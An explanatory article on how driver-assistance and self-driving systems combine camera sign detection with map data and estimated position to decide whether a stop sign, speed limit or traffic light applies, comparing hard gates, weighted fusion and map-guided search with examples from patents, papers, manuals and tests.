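# How driver-assistance systems use map position to decide whether a detected traffic sign applies

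## Why reading a sign correctly is not enough

Traffic-sign recognition finds road signs in a camera's view and either shows them to the driver or passes them to the car's speed control. The camera usually sits near the rear-view mirror, and software identifies each sign by its shapes and characters, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. A related function, intelligent speed assistance, shows the speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. It has been mandatory in new cars in the European Union since 2024, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

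Driver-assistance software can read every sign correctly and the car can still do the wrong thing, because many signs the camera detects are meant for other road users. One remedy is to compare each detected sign with a stored map and the car's estimated position, and to ignore signs detected where none would make sense. This check is limited because the position estimate is only approximate.

### Detection, applicability and response

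A driver-assistance system makes three decisions about a roadside sign. It first determines whether there is a sign and which one it is. It then decides whether the sign applies to this car, on this road and in this lane. If the sign applies, the system decides whether to display it, warn the driver or brake.

Detecting a sign and deciding whether it applies can fail separately. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records that a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in 2020 after mistaking a roadside Burger King logo for a stop sign. Better image recognition would have prevented that error because there was no stop sign to detect. It helps much less when the sign is real but applies to a neighbouring road. A reader commenting on brad's blog post *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign* (2020) argued that the car should be working out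 "do I stop at this intersection", and that the sign is only one input to that decision.

In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm describe software that detects signs up to 200 m away, then determines in a separate stage which ones are relevant. This second stage uses lane geometry from a map to keep only signs in the drivable area or within a set distance of it. It then drops signs that the camera sees from behind and signs more than 100 m away, a distance that leaves about 3.3 seconds to react at 30 m/s. Finally, a classifier checks whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, applies to the car's own path.

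The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance. It makes a similar distinction between the "applicable" speed limit, the legal maximum for the road the car is on, and the "perceived" limit, the one the system has arrived at. Under the regulation, a sign is applicable if it governs at least one lane of the carriageway, even when the car is in a different lane.

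The same regulation splits the response into three functions. An information function displays the limit, a warning function alerts the driver, and a speed control function is designed to keep the car at or below the limit, decelerating at no more than 3 m/s². Tesla's cars go further and can slow to a full stop for traffic lights and stop signs, using both cameras and GPS data, according to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*.

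A system also has less time to check a stop sign than a speed-limit sign. The European rules allow it up to two seconds after the car has passed a speed-limit sign to determine the new limit. For a stop sign, it must decide well before the car reaches the sign, because a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² needs about 32 m to stop.

The consequences of that decision depend on who is driving. In a letter to Tesla, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2022) defined Level 2 driver assistance as a feature that can control steering and speed at the same time. Ott points out in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the human remains the driver and must pay full attention to the road. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, there is no human behind the wheel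 at Levels 4 and 5, so nobody in the car can overrule a bad decision.

### Real signs, wrong car

Exits are the most common example. Suppose the main road has a limit of 80 km/h and a sign beside the exit lane shows 50. The camera in a car on the main road reads the 50 correctly, but that limit applies only to cars taking the exit. Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues built an early speed-limit assistant in Paris. In *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010), they argued that the car should ignore the 50 unless it later moves into the exit lane, so their software monitored the lane markings for lane changes as well as reading signs.

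Carmakers still list the problem in their manuals. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* warns of speed limit signs near the driver's lane that do not apply to it, at an exit or where a side road meets the main road. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* adds signs between diverging roads, on a nearby road or attached to another vehicle. The last group includes stickers on the backs of lorries, which *Traffic Sign Recognition System*, a chapter of a Honda CR-V manual, also mentions. Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* reports that early speed assistants in Europe read stickers on trailers, billboard advertisements and signs at the entrances to private sites.

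Billboards can also fool a car that brakes for signs. The Tesla owner Andy Weedman found that his Model 3, on Autopilot, kept braking hard in the middle of a road for no visible reason. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* recounts that the cause was a billboard urging drivers to stop for school buses, with a picture of a stop sign on it. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* adds that the braking recurred on the same stretch of road. The system arguably read the sign correctly, since the picture was of a stop sign. The image itself can provide some help. Lazar and colleagues flag a sign as "embedded" if it lies inside a larger panel, close to its surface and facing the same way. They had speed-limit discs on information boards in mind, but a similar test might catch the picture on a billboard.

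Map position alone does not always show whether a sign applies. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, a junction cancels the preceding speed limit, and Auto.cz reports that many systems keep showing a wrong limit afterwards. School-zone limits may depend on the time of day. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed limits in active school zones, though the agency has so far only agreed to evaluate the claim. At a junction with several sets of traffic lights, the system must work out which lights apply to the car's lane. *TLD-READY* (2024) describes a method that finds the arrows painted on the road, identifies the one for the car's lane, and then matches the lights to the arrows. It uses the painted arrows because they are larger and easier to see than the symbols in the lights.

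Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars over more than 7,200 km and checked whether each showed the correct speed limit at every point where the limit changed. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that the worst car was correct at 74.3% of those points and the best at 90.3%. When scored by distance, as in the European approval test, the same two cars achieved 91.3% and 98.39%. The errors include misread signs and outdated maps as well as signs for other roads, so the error rates are only an upper limit on how often the cars misjudged whether a sign applied.

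### Camera, position and map

A car can draw on a camera, satellite positioning and stored map data. Autocar notes that speed assistants use any one of these or a combination. The camera shows what is currently at the roadside, including temporary speed limit signs. The map records roads, junctions and, in some cases, individual sign positions as they were at the last survey. Satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS) locates the car on the map, so the system can relate what the camera sees to the map data.

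A raw satellite position may well fall in a field or on the wrong side of a central barrier. Map matching corrects this by assigning the position to the road the car is most likely on. When two roads run side by side, the assignment can be wrong, and the map data for the wrong road then appears reliable. Bargeton and colleagues encountered this problem during road tests. Their car had taken an exit with a limit of 50, but map matching still placed it on the main road, where the limit was 80, and the camera had detected the main road's 80 sign on the left. Because camera and map agreed on 80, a system that simply trusted their agreement would have applied the wrong limit. The team added a rule that the system accepts only decreasing limits on an exit lane.

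The detected sign also needs a position. The car calculates it by adding the sign's distance and direction, as measured by the camera, to its own estimated position, so any error in the car's position carries over to the sign. The camera's measurements add their own error. In a highway test, *Geo-locating Road Objects using Inverse Haversine Formula with NVIDIA Driveworks* (2024) reports errors of up to 4 m for signs within 15 m of a car averaging 45 km/h.

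### The location gate

A *location gate* is a rule that lets a detected sign take effect only if the map and the car's estimated position make that sign plausible at that location. In the simplest version, the software measures the distance from the detected sign to the nearest *mapped sign*, meaning a sign, signal or junction whose position the map stores. The gate accepts the detection if this distance is no greater than a set limit, called the *gate radius*.

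Stop signs are well suited to a map check because their locations are predictable. The Texas Department of Transportation (2006) requires a stop sign to be as close as practical to the intersection it regulates, so a system can flag a stop sign detected far from any intersection, even if its map shows intersections but no signs. Map-makers already use similar rules. *Navigational Rule Derivation* (2016) describes an algorithm that derives traffic rules from a list of sign positions. It assigns a sign to an intersection within 15 m or a road within 10 m, provided that the sign also faces roughly the right way. The algorithm uses these distances to build a map, not to decide whether a moving car should brake.

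A distance check alone will miss some signs that don't apply to the car. The 50 sign at the exit is genuine, and the map may place it correctly, so the gate must also check which road the sign governs. Some signs that do apply are not on any map. The European Commission requires approval tests for speed assistance to use limit signs whose positions are missing from the car's map at the start, so that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks. A gate that rejected every unmapped limit would fail these tests unless the car received the new sign's position in some other way, for instance from other vehicles.

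A school bus with its stop arm out is harder still, since the signal moves with the bus. According to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026), NHTSA is reviewing a recall of 2,895 Waymo driverless vehicles after numerous reports that they passed stopped school buses. The agency has not yet determined why the violations continued after a software update, and the article gives no evidence that a location gate was the cause.

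A gate is correct when it accepts a sign that applies to the car or rejects one that does not. A *false acceptance* lets through a detection that should have no effect, and a *false rejection* blocks a real sign that applies.

All four can happen on one street. Suppose a car approaches a junction with a real, mapped stop sign, and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign stands 40 m before the junction. The gate radius is 20 m. (These numbers are invented.) The *position error*, the distance between the car's actual and estimated positions, is 5 m on a good day and 30 m on a bad one, and on both days the estimated position is ahead of the car. Assume the camera measures distances perfectly.

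| Position error | Picture on the billboard | Real stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m ahead | Appears 35 m from the mapped sign: correct rejection | Appears 5 m from the mapped sign: correct acceptance |
| 30 m ahead | Appears 10 m from the mapped sign: false acceptance | Appears 30 m from the mapped sign: false rejection |

When the position error is small, the car drives past the billboard and stops at the junction. A large error can make the sign pictured on the billboard appear within 10 m of the mapped sign's position, and the real sign appear 30 m beyond it. A car that stops wherever the camera places the sign would then stop 40 m short of the junction, set off again and drive through it, unless the driver or another check intervened.

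### What each mistake costs

These two mistakes differ in severity. A false acceptance makes the car brake unnecessarily, risking a rear-end collision with a driver who has no reason to expect a stop. A false rejection sends the car into a junction where crossing traffic has the right of way.

A US investigation into needless braking by Tesla cars found little harm. NHTSA had 758 reports of unexpected braking in certain Model 3 and Model Y cars when it wrote to the company in 2022. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries among 695,000 cars. Drivers typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed and no car came to a complete stop, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* reports that the agency found these events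 generally created no significant risk of a rear-end collision.

That reassurance applies less to a stop-sign gate, because a car that wrongly accepts a stop sign will try to stop completely. Harder braking in heavier vehicles has a worse record. NHTSA's 2023 investigation of false emergency braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks included 24 reports involving a crash, 13 alleging an injury and one involving a death, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*.

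A single missed stop sign can be fatal. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran one in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, and that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on. NHTSA is also investigating reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, some of which ended in collisions and injuries. An attentive driver can in principle correct both needless braking and a failure to slow, but the driver will notice the braking, whereas a car that fails to slow gives no cue. Ott notes that, according to regulators, many of the Tesla drivers in accidents reported getting no warning.

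So for stop signs, a designer has good reason to lean towards accepting a detected sign. There is less reason to do so for a speed display, because a missed limit leaves the driver no worse off than in an older car, while repeated wrong limits may lead the driver to stop using the system. Awan quotes Thatcham's chief executive saying that drivers turn off a system that misreads limits. Wrong limits matter more when the display is linked to cruise control, since they can then cause harsh braking or acceleration.

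Leaning towards acceptance means using a wider gate. In the example, raising the radius from 20 m to 40 m lets the real stop sign through even on the bad day. But the billboard now gets through on the good day as well, when the 20 m gate would have blocked it. A forged stop sign at the same spot would also get through.

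## The ways a map position can limit a detected sign

The fixed gate radius is the simplest of several published ways to combine a camera with a map. An early patent, *Method and device for traffic sign recognition and navigation*, described connecting a sign-recognition device to a navigation device so that the two could exchange information. Later designs differ in how much influence the map has. In a hard gate, the map can rule out a detection, whereas in a weighted combination it only raises or lowers confidence in the detection. An image-region gate uses the map to choose which part of the camera image to search. Some systems also apply a mapped sign when the camera detects nothing.

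### Hard gates

A hard gate is a location gate that either keeps or discards a detection. The software looks up the nearest mapped sign of the detected type, or the nearest junction if the map stores no signs, and discards the detection if that sign or junction is beyond the gate radius. Some versions measure the distance from the detected sign and others from the car.

*Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals* (Nagao and Kashani, 2020), a patent held by the car-parts maker Denso, describes a strict map check. After the camera software identifies a stop sign, a separate module runs a series of checks. The sign must be red and eight-sided with white letters, the car's GPS coordinates must match a database entry that lists a stop sign, and the map must show a stop sign at that location. The patent's claims don't specify how close two sets of coordinates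 must be to count as a match.

If a check fails, the car turns off at least part of its automated driving until a workshop has serviced it, and warns the driver of a malicious attack. That makes sense for the threat the inventors had in mind, somebody plugging a device into the car's diagnostics port and corrupting the recognition software, but it would be drastic at roadworks. If a contractor put up a temporary stop sign that wasn't in the database, the car would ignore the sign and then disable some of its functions. A permanent sign missing from the database or a bad GPS fix beside a correctly mapped sign would have the same effect.

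*Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2016), a Google patent for self-driving cars, describes software that is much less strict about a mismatch. If the sign's coordinates match a mapped stop sign, and its apparent size and angle fit too, the software uses the map to look up which traffic the sign governs. If they don't match, the software keeps the sign and considers where it stands relative to the lanes, how high and how large it is, whether it is upside down, and whether a person, school bus or traffic cone is nearby. A small stop sign held up in the lane next to a person probably belongs to a crossing guard, so the car waits until the sign leaves the lane. An upside-down sign is probably hanging from somebody's hand, and the car can ignore it.

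This design requires far more from the car's sensors and software than a distance check does, but it is still better for stop signs, because a sign's absence from the map is weak evidence that the sign isn't real. Maps go out of date, and road crews put up signs without telling the map-maker.

### Distance from the car or from the sign

Nagao and Kashani's patent compares the car's coordinates with the map in its matching step, while Silver and colleagues' patent compares the sign's.

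A gate centred on the car accepts a detection whenever the car's estimated position is within the gate radius of a mapped sign. This gate is easy to build because the software doesn't have to estimate the distance to the detected sign. But the radius has to cover the distance at which the car must decide. At 50 km/h, that is the 32 m stopping distance plus a margin for reaction time and position error, or about 50 m in total.

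The billboard in the earlier example stands 40 m before the junction. The 50 m gate opens when the car is 50 m from the junction, 10 m before it reaches the billboard, so the gate accepts the picture of a stop sign even if the car knows its position perfectly. A gate with a 20 m radius centred on the mapped sign rejects the picture, because the billboard is 40 m from that sign.

Position errors affect the two gates differently. If the car's estimated position is 30 m behind its real one, the 50 m car-centred gate doesn't open until the car is 20 m from the junction, too late for a gentle stop. The same error makes the 20 m sign-centred gate reject the real stop sign throughout the approach, as in the earlier example.

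The camera's errors also affect the sign-centred gate. If the camera misjudges distance by 10%, the software places a sign 50 m away 5 m from its true position. If the car's heading estimate is off by 2 degrees, the same sign shifts sideways by about 1.7 m. Both errors shrink as the car approaches, so the software could start with a wide radius and tighten it, though there is little time to do this for a stop sign.

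### Road, heading and road class

A four-way stop has a sign on every approach, often within 20 m of each other, so distance alone isn't enough to identify the sign that applies to the car. Silver and colleagues describe a junction where the sensors detect two stop signs at once. The software matches each one to the map by location and angle, and concludes that only one governs the car's approach.

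Heading is a useful check because it doesn't depend much on position. An error of 20 m in a car's estimated position doesn't change the direction it is travelling, and on a straight road the sign for the crossing street still faces about 90 degrees away from the car. *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*, a proposal by developers of the open-source self-driving system Autoware, describes a similar filter for traffic lights. It starts with the signals within a given distance in the half-circle ahead of the car, then keeps those that apply to the car's lane. The lane filter needs a much more accurate position, because lanes are only about 3.5 m wide and an error of 2 m can put the car in the wrong one.

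The coarsest check uses road class. Nagao and Kashani suggest rejecting a stop sign detected on a highway, or anywhere with a speed limit above some threshold. They also suggest rejecting any sign showing a limit above 25 mph in a residential area. These rules need a map of roads but not of signs. They also tolerate large position errors along the road, because a motorway continues for many kilometres.

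Rules that reject a sign because of the car's map position are weakest at the edges of the motorway. Map matching can still place the car on the main carriageway after it has taken an exit, as happened in Bargeton and colleagues' road tests. If the exit ramp ends at a stop sign, a rule that rejects stop signs on motorways would then reject a real one, just where a fast-moving car meets crossing traffic. It would be safer to suspend the rule near exits and wherever a local road runs close alongside.

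### Weighing the map against the camera

A hard gate with a 20 m radius treats a sign 21 m from its mapped position exactly like one 500 m away. It also ignores how clearly the camera saw the sign. A weighted combination uses both facts, and the usual tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in its odds form:

P(A | x, m) / P(B | x, m) = [P(A | m) / P(B | m)] × [p(x | A) / p(x | B)]

Here A and B are two candidate signs, x is the camera image and m is the map information for the road. The first ratio on the right is the odds of A against B on such a road, based on the map alone. The second measures how much better the image fits A than B. Multiplying them is valid only if what a given sign looks like doesn't depend on the map information. That seems a safe assumption, since an 80 sign looks the same on any road.

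Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, applied the rule to German speed limits. In their example, the camera looks at an 80 sign on a motorway. The digits are printed off-centre, and the classifier scores the image at 0.50 for a 60 sign and 0.45 for an 80. The camera alone would therefore choose 60. The map records a limit of 80. The team gives a sign that agrees with the map a weight of 1, and any other permitted sign a weight of 0.7. The odds of 80 against 60 are then:

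(1 / 0.7) × (0.45 / 0.50) = 1.43 × 0.90 = 1.29

The software now correctly chooses 80. If 60 and 80 had been the only candidates, the map would have raised the probability of 80 from 47% to 56%.

The map shifts the odds only slightly, so that a temporary sign can still override it. Suppose a roadworks sign really does show 60, and the camera sees it well enough to score 60 at 0.80 and 80 at 0.10 (both scores are invented). The odds of 80 fall to 1.43 × (0.10 / 0.80), or about 0.18, so the software clearly favours 60. If the map has no limit for the road, the software relies on the camera alone.

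A wrong position has little effect as long as the map's influence stays this small. The software may look up the limit for a neighbouring road, but that can only change a close decision. A careful system would also reduce the map's weight when it is uncertain which road the car is on. For example, the car might be equally likely to be on a road with a limit of 80 or on a parallel one with a limit of 60. If each sign had a weight of 1 on its own road and 0.7 on the other, both would average 0.85 and the decision would depend on the camera. *Improvement of multisensor fusion in speed limit determination by quantifying navigation reliability* proposes a similar correction, which discounts the map according to how reliable the navigation data are. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that can leave some belief unassigned.

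The zeros in the method are more dangerous than the weights, because a zero multiplied by any camera score rules out the sign, however clearly the camera sees it. Bahlmann and colleagues assign a probability of zero to limits they consider impossible for the class of road, such as anything above 60 on an urban street. This prevents the software from misreading a 40 in town as a 90. They also assign zero to any limit higher than the one in the map, assuming that real limits differ from the map only by being lower, as at roadworks. If the authorities raise a limit after the last map update, the software will therefore keep rejecting the new sign. It will also reject a real 80 sign if a position error makes it look up a parallel road with a limit of 60. It would reject a temporary 40 on a motorway as well, because the rules allow nothing below 60 there.

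Production cars have made a similar mistake. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě* reports that a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 both ignored the 150 km/h limit on the Czech D3 motorway. Their data dated from when the national maximum was 130 km/h, and whatever method the cars used, that old maximum overrode the roadside sign.

The numbers have little evidence behind them. A full table for 29 sign classes, six street types and 16 possible map values would hold 2,784 probabilities, and estimating them would take hundreds of thousands of labelled road segments. Bahlmann and colleagues didn't have that data, so they wrote rules based on German traffic law and tuned the 0.7 by experiment, in a way they call ad hoc. They demonstrate the result on a single sign and leave a quantitative test for later. Siemens nevertheless patented the idea in Bahlmann, Baratoff and colleagues' *Multi-modal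 speed limit assistant* (2014). A related patent from Continental and its partners, Groitzsch, Fechner and colleagues' *Method and device for identifying traffic-relevant information* (2013), describes a method that also evaluates the camera images and the map data separately at first.

Hana Stolařová, who leads development of sign reading at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides whether the system gives more weight to the map or the camera. During the magazine's test drive in Prague, the system read a 100 from a sticker on a bus, even though the car was in a town, and Stolařová could not immediately explain why. A strict road-class rule like the one in Bahlmann and colleagues' method would have rejected the 100.

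Timing is also a problem, because a speed-limit sign usually stands where one map segment ends and the next begins. The camera sees the sign from the first segment, but the limit applies to the second. Bahlmann and colleagues suggest either waiting a few seconds until the car has entered the new segment or looking up the next segment in advance, though the next segment is ambiguous at a fork. Waiting is acceptable for a speed display, but the software has to look ahead for a stop sign.

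### Searching only where the map puts a light

Traffic lights need a different approach, because a map can record where a light hangs but not whether it is red. A camera at a large junction may also see several lights, including some for other lanes and some at the next junction. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011), a Google paper, describes using a map of the lights' three-dimensional positions to predict where they will appear in the camera image. The map also stores what each light controls. The software then searches the predicted part of the image, called the *region of interest*.

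The best-documented version belongs to Apollo, the open-source self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* sets out the steps for version 2.0:

1. The software repeatedly queries the map for lights ahead of the car's estimated position. The map stores each light as four corner points in three dimensions.
2. It projects those points into the camera image, which gives a box where the light should appear.
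3. It chooses between two cameras. The telephoto camera shows the light larger, so the software uses it whenever all the lights fit in its view, and otherwise switches to the wide-angle camera.
4. It draws a larger box around the projected one. Errors in the camera calibration, the position and the map can put the projection well away from the real light, and the larger box absorbs them.
5. A neural network looks for lights inside the larger box. If it finds more than expected, the software selects among them by detection score, position and shape.
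6. A second network identifies the colour, and a final step checks it against the recent past. A yellow straight after a red, for example, counts as red until the light turns green.

*Fooling Perception via Location*, by Tang, Shen and Chen, covers Apollo 5.0 and describes the selection in step 5 more simply, saying that Apollo takes the detected light closest to the projected box. The size of the larger box is a tolerance, like a gate radius but in pixels. By default, Apollo 6.0 makes the larger box 2.5 times the size of the projected light and at least 270 pixels across.

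An image-region gate compares directions rather than distances, so it is sensitive to sideways position errors but tolerates errors along the road, which are the ones that affect a stop-sign gate. For a light 50 m ahead and 5 m above the camera, an estimated position 3 m too far to one side moves the projection by about 3.4 degrees, while one 3 m too far forward moves it by less than 0.4 degrees. Tang and colleagues exploited this sensitivity in a simulated attack, where false GPS signals shifted the car's estimated position sideways by 3 m and led the car to obey a green light at the next junction. An error in heading does even more harm, since it shifts the projection by the same angle at any distance.

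*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) is unusual in stating its tolerance in metres. The software, running on a converted Ford Escape in Vitória, Brazil, starts searching when the car is within 100 m of a mapped light. It projects a sphere of 1.5 m radius around the light's mapped position into the image and discards every detection whose centre lies outside the projected sphere. It then takes the light's state from the remaining detection closest to a mapped light.

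A sphere with a radius of 1.5 m is feasible because the car locates itself with a laser scanner, with errors of 0.28 m along the road and 0.14 m across it. The radius is about five times the larger error. A car using an ordinary satellite receiver, with errors of several metres, would repeatedly discard the correct light.

When the map lacks a light, Apollo has no projected box to search, so the car can drive past a red light in plain view. The same can happen with temporary lights at roadworks. *TLD-READY* notes that such systems work only on streets where somebody has annotated the lights, and that few maps include the mounting heights that the projection needs. When the position is wrong, the box may contain the wrong light or none. If it contains none, Apollo reports the state as unknown, and the car then stops, according to Tang and colleagues.

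*aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the missing-light problem by searching the whole image before projecting the mapped lights into it. The software, built for the University of Toronto's self-driving car, gives each possible pairing of a detected light and a mapped one a mismatch score, based on how far apart the two boxes are and how much they differ in size. It rules out pairs whose mismatch exceeds a maximum or whose lights are of different types, then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total score.

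The software keeps a detected traffic light even if it matches no light on the map. It estimates the light's distance from the standard size of a traffic light and starts tracking the light once it has appeared in two consecutive frames. New and temporary lights therefore still count, and a large position error reduces accuracy somewhat but doesn't make the software discard the light. This also weakens protection against false detections, because the software can track anything that looks like a traffic light for two frames.

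Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015), in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, compromise by combining an image-region gate with weighting. They size the search region according to the current uncertainty of the car's position and the map, so that it contains the light with 99.99% confidence. Within it, they weight each detection by its closeness to the predicted position. As the position estimate gets worse, the region grows, and in the extreme it covers the whole image.

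The team tested this on more than 30 km of driving in and around Oxford, on routes with 102 traffic lights. They simulated positioning systems ranging from a £35 consumer receiver to an inertial system costing over £100,000. Using the map improved precision, the share of detections that were correct, by up to 40% and cut computing time to about a tenth. Corrected satellite positioning, which they modelled with an uncertainty of 0.6 m, did about as well as the most accurate method. Knowing only how many lights to expect in the picture, without their positions, also helped. The method looks only for lights that are in the map, so, like Apollo, it cannot detect new ones.

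### Signs that come from the map alone

In all these designs, the software uses the map to evaluate signs the camera has detected. A sign supplied by the map, by contrast, needs no camera detection. The software matches the car to a road and direction of travel, looks up the next mapped sign or the speed limit for that stretch, and applies it when the car's estimated position reaches the right point.

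This helps most when something hides the sign. In Silver and colleagues' patent, the car can respond to a mapped stop sign that its sensors have not detected. Auto.cz gives the example of a motorway whose entrance sign is covered or missing, where the car can still determine from its position that motorway rules apply. The method also supplies limits that are not posted on numbered signs, such as the general limit in a town. According to a Mercedes-Benz manual, Traffic Sign Assist uses map data when the car enters or leaves a municipality or changes roads.

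If the map lacks the sign, this method contributes nothing and the car depends on its camera. A temporary limit is worse, because the map still supplies the old limit as if it were current, and the car will use it unless the software lets the camera's reading override the map. The hardest case is a sign that the authorities have removed, because the camera detects nothing there, just as it would if a lorry were blocking a real sign. To tell the two apart, the software would need to confirm that the camera had a clear view of the place where the sign should be.

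If the position is wrong, the sign takes effect in the wrong place. At 50 km/h, a 30 m error makes a displayed speed limit change about two seconds early or late, which few drivers would mind. The same error at a mapped stop sign could stop the car 30 m short of the line or in the middle of the junction. It therefore seems wise to use the map to prepare the car to stop, and to set the exact stopping point with a camera that can detect the line or the edge of the crossing road.

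For traffic lights, the map can at most give the car a reason for caution. Apollo stops at a mapped light that it cannot find. Possatti and colleagues' car also slows, to a halt if necessary, when it has discarded every detection near a mapped light. Stopping is reasonable if a red light is hidden, but if the city has removed the light and nobody has updated the map, the car will stop at an open junction and wait indefinitely for a green light.

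## What production cars are known to do

Carmakers rarely disclose which of these designs they use. None appears to have published a gate radius, or even confirmed that its cars have a location gate. The evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, consists of owners' manuals, approval rules, a few instrumented tests and drivers' reports. Manuals are the makers' own accounts, but they are usually vague and written partly to limit liability. Approval rules specify what a car must achieve, but not how. Instrumented tests record what a car did, but only in situations the testers chose. Drivers encounter more unusual situations, but they seldom know what their car's map contained at the time.

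### Tesla's manuals

Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control is the best-documented function that brakes for signs. According to Tesla's manual, it is more accurate when the car has the most recent maps, but it relies primarily on the cameras because even the latest maps omit some traffic lights and stop signs. The car may therefore ignore a junction hidden by a tree, a large vehicle, a steep hill or a sharp bend.

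Tesla's cars are unlikely to reject a detected stop sign just because the map doesn't show one nearby. Tesla cites gaps in the map as a reason to rely on the cameras, which would make little sense if a gap were enough to block a detection.

Several other designs are consistent with the manual. A gate could require a mapped junction rather than a mapped sign, since a map may well contain a junction but not its stop sign. The software could weigh the map against the camera, as in Bahlmann and colleagues' method, or use the map only to start looking for a sign earlier. "Greater accuracy" could describe any of these. Tesla also states that the car may or may not stop for temporary stop signs and traffic lights, for example at roadworks. A junction gate would produce that behaviour, because roadworks are often between junctions, but so would a camera system trained on few examples of temporary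 signs.

Tesla attributes only one response directly to the map. If the map data show that the car's road ends at a T-junction, the car slows to a stop and the driver has to take over the steering. The car may not stop if the T-junction is missing from the map or has neither a stop sign nor a stop line. So the software has the positions of at least some junctions, which it would need to reject stop signs that aren't at a junction. Tesla doesn't disclose whether the software does this.

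Tesla's cars seem to rely heavily on the camera image to decide which traffic lights apply. The display shows a light in bold if the car will respond to it and faded if it won't. Tesla's examples of faded lights are those at an angle to the camera or in a neighbouring lane.

The driver is a further check, but a weaker one for stop signs than for traffic lights. The car slows even for a green light, and it stops unless the driver briefly presses the accelerator or the car is following another one through. At a stop sign, a brief press has no effect until the car has stopped, so a driver who notices the car slowing for a sign that doesn't apply has to take over.

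The description also dates back to at least June 2020. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) reports the same combination of forward-facing cameras and GPS data in that month's manual. Tesla has updated the software many times since without changing this wording, so it is weak evidence of the current design.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* is the manual page for its more advanced software, which also makes turns and changes lanes under the driver's supervision. It makes almost the same statement about maps, that the software uses mainly the cameras and is more accurate with recent maps. Tesla adds that neural networks process the camera images and make the driving decisions, and that in rare cases the car may not stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light. It doesn't explain how the software uses the map data. If they are one more input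 to a neural network, there may be no fixed gate radius. The map's influence would then depend on what the network learned in training, and it could vary from one junction to the next.

### An instrumented test in Wisconsin

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Tesla’s Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, tested the older function on public roads. They drove a Tesla Model Y at night through junctions in four Wisconsin cities, while GPS recorders logged its position ten times a second and a camera filmed through the windscreen. They tested stop signs at only one junction, on a road with a 50 mph limit, and recorded three approaches at each of four cruising speeds (25, 35, 45 and 50 mph). In these recordings the car slowed and stopped at the line shown on its screen.

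The team then fitted a standard car-following model to the recordings, treating the stop line as a stationary car ahead. They concluded that the Tesla starts slowing early. It would be useful to know how early, because that distance limits how long a gate could wait before deciding. The fitted model can't supply it. With the team's values for stopping, the model's equation is:

dv/dt = 0.75 × [V(s) − v] − 0.81 × v

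Here v is the car's speed, s is its distance from the line, and V(s) is the ideal speed at that distance in the model. Far from the line, V(s) is the cruising speed, so the first term is zero for a car cruising at 50 mph (22.4 m/s). The second term gives a deceleration of about 18 m/s², about twice what tyres allow on a dry road. Taken literally, the equation makes the car brake this hard however far away the line is. The recordings are public, so somebody could still measure the distance from them.

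These tests can't show whether the car has a location gate. The stop signs stood at real junctions, so the camera and the map presumably agreed. A car would stop there whether it had a gate, had no gate, or relied on map data alone. To tell the designs apart, a tester would have to make the camera and the map disagree. The table gives the expected result for four simple designs, assuming a small position error and a gate too narrow to reach a sign placed between junctions.

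| Test | Camera alone | Gate on mapped signs | Gate on mapped junctions | Map alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped stop sign in plain view | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| New stop sign at a mapped junction | Stops | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Stop sign placed between junctions | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Mapped stop sign under a cover | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

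Each design produces a different pattern of results across the four tests. The Wisconsin team ran only the first test, which was enough to describe how the car brakes.

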